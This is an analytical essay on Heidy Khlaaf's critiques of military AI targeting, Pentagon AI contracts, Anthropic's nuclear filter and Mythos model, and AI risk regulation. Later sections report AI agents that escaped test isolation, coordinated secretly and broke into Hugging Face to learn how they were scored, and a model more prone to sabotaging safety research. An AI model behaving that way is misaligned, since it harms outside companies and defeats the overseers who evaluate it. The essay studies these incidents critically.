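Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to striking it a kill chain. Khlaaf objects to the popular picture of a single killer robot because an army may use a different algorithm at each step and feed each one's output into the next. AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project made with the monitoring group Airwars and released in July 2026, illustrates this sequence.

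Suppose a chain has four stages, each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then:

chance that all four are right = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561, or about 66%

About a third of cases would contain at least one error, though each stage looks fairly good by itself.

Real stages are rarely independent. If one outdated file misleads all four in the same cases, all four are right 90% of the time, compared with 66% for independent stages. But the errors are harder to notice because the stages agree. A later stage can also catch an earlier mistake. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an interview about the project, Khlaaf described an Israeli system that misread the Arabic for "payment" as "payload" and added people to a target list. Someone caught that error, but she doubts that people under time pressure will catch such errors reliably.

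Khlaaf and Myers West give an example of a later stage in targeting that could add to an earlier error. Israel estimated how many civilians a strike might affect by counting mobile phones near the target, which missed phones that were switched off and children who had none. If a bad translation had put the wrong person on the target list, the phone count could not have corrected the mistake and could also have understated how many others would die.

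### Where the accuracy figures come from

In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Khlaaf said that Maven's accuracy was as low as 30% in some situations and that such models averaged as low as 50%, "not far from flipping a coin". She contrasts figures like these with the very high reliability that defence standards demand, which is more than 99.99% at the highest safety integrity level (SIL).

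The Maven figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. They measure how often soldiers and Maven recognised a tank in various kinds of imagery, according to The Kyiv Independent. Soldiers were right 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, though Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Khlaaf's average of 50% is lower than the published 60%, although she later gave Democracy Now! a range of 30% to 60%. The comparison with a coin toss doesn't work, because a system that guessed among many kinds of object would be right much less than 50% of the time. The data also predates the use of Claude in Iran and doesn't measure how well a language model ranks targets.

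Her other example is an Air Force targeting model that "they thought had 90% accuracy" but that had only 25% in practice. The original account is a Defense One article, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, based on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson. Developers first gave an experimental program data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. When they switched to data from a sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The 90% was the program's own confidence during the second test, not a measured accuracy that then fell to 25%.

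The true story supports Khlaaf's method better than her version does. A change in viewing angle put the program outside the conditions it was trained on, and an operational design domain should record that kind of limit. The program's misplaced confidence is a separate hazard, because an operator who sees "90%" on a screen has less reason to check. However, Simpson blamed the training data and didn't think the Air Force should give up on such systems.

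Both examples also involve image recognition built for military tasks, the kind of system Khlaaf prefers to commercial general-purpose models. She says research has shown that the general-purpose models are much less accurate, but these figures can't confirm that.

The comparison with 99.99% is also flawed because a SIL grades a safety function, not a model's accuracy. Soldiers who recognise tanks 84% of the time would fall short of even SIL 1, which starts at 90%, but nobody concludes that armies can't use soldiers. A system with an inaccurate model can still be acceptably safe if something else reliably stops the dangerous errors. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between missing a real tank, which may lose a battle, and mistaking a bus for a tank, which may kill the passengers.

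Her point survives in a different form. In a targeting system the main safety function is usually the person who reviews each recommendation. Suppose 40% of recommendations were wrong and the government would accept one wrong strike in every 10,000 recommendations (both numbers are invented). Then:

allowed failure rate of the review = (1/10,000) ÷ 0.4 = 0.00025, or 0.025%

Human review would have to meet Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 3, which a person glancing at a screen is unlikely to do. The less accurate the model, the more the military depends on the reviewer, so Khlaaf is right to ask for evidence about both the model and the reviewer.

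### Human review and the cost of delay

Defence officials argue that slow adoption has its own dangers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and cited AI's value in targeting cycles, among other uses (Washington Examiner, *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, says AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days, so commanders can decide before an enemy reacts. He adds that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. The brief *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) presents Maven as a success story of cooperation between soldiers and commercial software companies.

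In a 2025 Air Force experiment, algorithms produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans wouldn't have worked, Freedberg reported in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The general in charge concluded that humans must keep checking the plans, and he expected later versions to make fewer errors. But subtle mistakes take the most expertise and time to find, so checking for them takes away some of the speed advantage.

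Khlaaf's main reply is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it against other evidence. She told PBS that the military hopes to select a thousand targets an hour with Maven and says 20 people can do what once took 2,000. If the same 20 people reviewed all thousand targets, each target would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That is longer than the "few seconds" she says operators typically have, but hardly enough to find out whether a building has changed hands.

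Khlaaf concludes that, in practice, autonomous weapons differ only superficially from decision support, where a person approves each target. Anthropic has said its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the AI Now Institute argues that they must then be too unreliable for decision support as well. That inference holds only if human review adds almost no protection, but a reviewer with ten minutes, independent imagery and the authority to refuse is a real safeguard. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) offers a better test, urging the Pentagon to ask how far people retain control of the whole system instead of whether a human is in the loop.

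Critics of military AI often cite the American missile that hit a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. Khlaaf says it remains unclear whether AI contributed. Air Force Times reported that former officials blamed humans and outdated data. According to The Decoder, the military had been using an ageing target database whose automated replacement was years behind schedule, and some targeting experts think an automatic comparison with public maps could catch such errors. Faster adoption of software for checking targets might have saved lives, but the Pentagon had moved much faster on software for generating them.

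Many military uses of AI don't involve targeting. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* gives the example of logistics, where the US Defense Logistics Agency counts more than 200 uses, and suggests that guardrails might differ by use. Khlaaf's method leads to the same conclusion, because a model that schedules repairs needs a different safety case from one that selects people to kill.

### The 2026 contracts

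The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) used newly released contracts, among more than 400 pages obtained through a lawsuit, to show how closely the labs now work with the military. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses including intelligence, logistics and "warfighting". Anthropic later refused to allow its models on classified networks without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. By May, seven other companies had agreements for classified networks, according to Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026). A federal judge overturned the Pentagon's decision on Anthropic in August.

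OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 allows the company's engineers to work alongside combat commands. The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes the kind of testing Khlaaf wants.

Another document described OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the wording. The Pentagon says the phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI. The document is therefore evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI agreed to.

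Khlaaf took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards on the model being used". But by her own definition of safety, refusals are a minor safeguard. How often a model refuses does not show how accurately it identifies targets, and an unexpected refusal during an operation could be a hazard. Her stronger objection is to private companies deciding which limits apply in war, because she considers that decision a duty of states. This objection applies equally to labs that insist on strict limits and labs that accept loose ones.

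The contracts also have the labs supply the Pentagon with "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers their own future models might pose. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and said the labs' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit them, such as an arms race. A supplier's forecast can't replace an independent assessment, though the Pentagon has good reason to ask the labs, since they know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. The unredacted parts of the contracts that The Intercept described don't mention an independent assessment.

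## Her disputes over the labs' claims in 2025 and 2026, and the later evidence

In her public disputes with Anthropic and OpenAI, Khlaaf has also repeatedly complained that the labs give little evidence for their risk forecasts. Events in 2026 have made it possible to check several of her objections.

### The nuclear-weapons filter

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that detects conversations in which someone wants Claude's help with a nuclear weapon. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Anthropic reasoned that reactors and bombs rely on the same physics, so a model that can teach people about reactors might come to help them with bombs. A private company can't easily judge where that danger begins, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The NNSA has that knowledge, and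 it regarded the work as part of its job of guarding against nuclear threats. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

Khlaaf considers the promise behind the filter a magic trick and "security theater", according to an article that the AI Now Institute excerpted. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the filter has nothing to block.

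She has a point about testing. If government experts question a model and get no dangerous answers, the test doesn't show whether the model has good safeguards or just lacks the information. Someone trying to build a nuclear bomb would also need enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply.

But her argument holds only if secrets are the only dangerous information and models continue to lack them. A model could also help by collecting scattered public information or correcting a user's mistakes. In her own Codex analysis, Khlaaf didn't assume that a model too weak to help with weapons would stay that way. By the method used there, installing a filter before it is needed is an ordinary precaution.

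Like Maven's figures for tanks, the 96% figure counts missed dangers and false alarms together. If the filter missed 4% of dangerous conversations, it would fall in the band for SIL 1. That would be respectable for one of several safeguards but poor for the only one. The best evidence on whether Claude needed a filter would be what the NNSA's experts learned from Claude, but a nuclear weapons agency has good reason to keep that secret.

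### Whether models can go beyond their training data

Khlaaf relied on a broader version of the same assumption in *Mind the Gap* and in her 2025 paper with Myers West. In both, she and her co-authors wrote that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data.

A mathematical result has since refuted this as a general claim. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as the hardest problems in a large class called NP. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the training data can't have contained a proof. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also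 released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

A defender of Khlaaf could answer that the training data contained the methods of mathematics, even if it lacked this proof. The same is true of human mathematicians' education, and the answer concedes a point her argument depends on. If a model can combine known methods into an unknown result, it may also be able to work out some secrets that its training data lacks. However, weapons design also depends on experimental measurements, which a model can't get by reasoning.

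In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested the reliability of 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

A simple calculation shows how a small error rate can produce a drop of that size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, then:

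chance of five correct answers in a row = 0.97⁵ = 0.859, or about 86%

The five tries are an illustration, and the models' errors were not spread evenly. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, a concern for anyone who wants to use a general model to interpret drone footage. But the researchers started from questions that a model had gotten wrong, so their figures don't give an error rate for any particular job.

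The proofs and the exam results fit together because a mathematician with a proof checker can throw away failures. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success. Then:

chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993, or about 99%

A soldier who asks the same model one question of equal difficulty, with no way to check the answer, gets a correct answer 1% of the time. So a model can be capable enough to make a nuclear filter worthwhile and still be too unreliable for targeting. Khlaaf's argument about military use depends only on models being unreliable, but her argument against the filter depends on a limit to their capability, and the evidence for that limit has become much weaker.

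### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, so they could fix their software first. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. The model also produced 181 usable attacks on the Firefox browser, compared with two from the company's previous best model.

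Khlaaf objected that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. In remarks that the AI Now Institute excerpted, she added that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image and made it harder for experts to validate the claims. Henry Ajder, another commentator in the same article, disagreed that this was security theatre and said the claims "appear to be substantial".

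Anthropic did publish one outside check, in which security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity rating in 89% of cases. The security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie called this impressive but incomplete in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. Researchers had found that similar models detected nearly every real bug but also reported plausible flaws in already repaired code.

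Contractors' agreement with a model's severity ratings doesn't show how often the model reports flaws that aren't real. Suppose a model reports 2,000 flaws, of which 200 are real, and staff remove the false ones before contractors see the rest. The contractors might agree with 89% of the severity ratings. They might agree just as often if the model had reported only 210 flaws, including the same 200 real ones, but staff would have had far fewer reports to check.

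Schneier and Lie addressed the missing comparison, pointing out that the security company Aisle had replicated many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Aisle's result is a reason to doubt that Mythos was as far ahead as the announcement implied, though recognising a flaw someone has already described is easier than finding it first.

Much better evidence of the model's ability came three months later. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which for a key of 128-bit strength would cut an attacker's work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model found the attack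 in 60 hours, with about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com (September 2026).

A false-positive rate matters little for a result like this, because cryptographers can check the attack itself. The two years of review also provide a comparison like the one Khlaaf wanted, though it is with human experts and in cryptography. By August, people who had taken her objection to mean that Mythos's abilities were mostly marketing had good reason to change their minds.

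The evidence on ordinary software flaws is harder to interpret. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported on a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed. Some of the rest may be false alarms, but many may be real flaws that overworked volunteers haven't reached. The low repair rate therefore doesn't show a high false-positive rate, and Khlaaf's original question about false positives remains unanswered.

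Her complaint about the reporting also applies to later models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results because those results depend on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. The reviewers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with others and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

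The same review gives some reason to doubt her suspicion that labs exaggerate danger to look responsible. Britain's AI safety institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included that result in its document, but under a reassuring headline, and the reviewers thought the company had understated the problem.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

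In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's account of the break-in included many of the messages the agents had left for one another. Much of the press coverage was about rogue AI. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this" well before the agents reached Hugging Face's data.

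Anirudh Dinesh argues for her view in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, drawing on an investigation by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. OpenAI had deliberately disabled many security safeguards for the test, and it said those safeguards would have detected the intrusions. Dinesh also objects that OpenAI translated the agents' clipped notes into fluent first-person sentences, which made them sound like a person thinking aloud. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini agents had got into three companies' systems during tests, again because someone had set up the test environment badly.

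METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

These explanations are compatible. The break-in required both agents that would attack an outside company to learn about their scores and an environment that let them. Removing either would have prevented it. Both fit in Khlaaf's own hazard table, with the agents' tendency as the hazard and the disabled safeguards as the trigger.

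METR's findings also affect how good the security has to be. Suppose a barrier stops 99.9% of attempts and 700 agents each make one independent attempt. Then:

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ = 0.504, or about 50%

If the agents share what they learn, the others can repeat one agent's success. Security engineers already design for large numbers of automated attackers, so Khlaaf could fairly call this ordinary engineering. But they do so only when they expect such attackers, and OpenAI had treated the agents as isolated. Someone who dismissed the agents' behaviour as science fiction would probably make the same mistake.

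Her explanation has a practical advantage, because companies know how to switch safeguards back on but don't yet know how to train away the tendency METR described. It is less reassuring about the future, because containment has to work against every later model, and a more capable one may find weaknesses that the engineers missed.

### Extinction and falsifiability

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano, a longtime safety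 researcher who had expected AI to advance fairly gradually, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Khlaaf called such threats "fear-mongering" in a *Nature* feature and said she was far more worried about AI's low reliability in life-or-death settings. She told CNN that "scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," a quotation the AI Now Institute republished.

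Some of this criticism of the numbers is fair. Hubinger gave humanity a nearly 90% chance of surviving the decade, so its survival wouldn't show that his estimate was wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, says that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which criticizes a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains a more careful version of her objection. It concedes that nobody should have to produce an unfriendly superintelligence before warning about one. But it argues that a prediction about future systems is credible only if it follows from a theory supported by evidence, and that a theory that predicts nothing about present systems is unfalsifiable in practice.

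Researchers who take the risk seriously can meet that standard in part. Their theory predicts that as models become more capable, some will work around restrictions, interfere with oversight or pursue a score by means nobody intended. Evaluators can test for this now, and the findings on Mythos 5 and on the Hugging Face agents fit that prediction. They don't establish that such behaviour leads to extinction. If more capable models showed steadily less of it under hard testing, that would count against the theory. So would a long failure to acquire the abilities that loss of control requires. The 2026 International AI Safety Report said current systems lack those abilities.

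Other researchers have tested the last step. A RAND scientist, writing in Scientific American, described a project that treated extinction by AI as a hypothesis to disprove. His team concluded that engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone they reached, but that isolated communities would make it very hard to kill everyone. Ordinary climate change, even if AI accelerated it, would leave people somewhere to live. Safety engineers work similarly, starting with a feared outcome and asking what would have to happen first.

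Another argument for caution doesn't require a precise probability. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) argues that when the stakes are this high, uncertainty is enough to justify care and research. Anyone who dismisses the risk must either be confident that it is negligible or think that people should ignore a non-negligible risk, and Chappell finds both positions unreasonable.

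It would be hard for Khlaaf to reject this consistently. If nobody knows a targeting model's failure rate, she would put the burden of proof on its developer, and it is hard to see why that rule should not also apply when the possible harm is larger.

Her answer is that engineers estimate the risk of accidents they have never seen by combining measured failure rates for pumps, valves and operators. Estimates of extinction risk can draw on few such measurements. That is a good reason to distrust the 10% figure and to ask the labs for better evidence, but it doesn't support a figure near zero.

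### Independent oversight and industry standards

In *Why AI companies can't be trusted to self-regulate*, published in *Nature* on 22 September 2026, Khlaaf argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as high-risk industries from aviation to banking do. The AI Now Institute quotes her response to the objection that outside inspectors would endanger trade secrets. She says inspectors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

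By then, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about their own industry organisation to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who argued that rapid progress requires testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

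The best arguments for this approach are that tests for a new model can go out of date within months and that the people who know how to write them mostly work at the labs. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic say shared practices, developed alongside government oversight, could also prevent a "race to the bottom".

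However, FINRA is a more demanding model than "self-regulation" suggests. Brokerage firms have to join it, as Lawfare explains. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and requires that most of its directors come from outside the industry. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. A body with those features would satisfy much of what Khlaaf asks for, but a voluntary one would not. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Fortune (2026) that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary body, but that there must be a clear plan for moving beyond it.

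Another proposal is to move testing outside the labs. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would create independent verifiers, and Freedman and Hadfield argue in Fortune (2026) that this would build expertise outside the companies. But it wouldn't automatically remove the conflict of interest. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that developers who choose their own auditors can favour lenient ones, and recommends compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. Insurance works less well for the worst losses, which an insurer couldn't pay.

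By December the labs were no longer defending only voluntary rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. This weakens any claim that the labs simply want to avoid regulation, but it does not settle who will write the limits.

In October, Anthropic circulated a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026), journalist in residence at Khlaaf's institute, calls the bill "remarkably self-serving". His judgement is harsh, since the wording follows California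 law and Congress could change it. The bill contains numbers, which Khlaaf has long asked for, but they limit only the severity of the harm, not its probability, and they were proposed by a company that would have to obey them. The bill also wouldn't let the government block a medical model for missing cancers, however many patients died.
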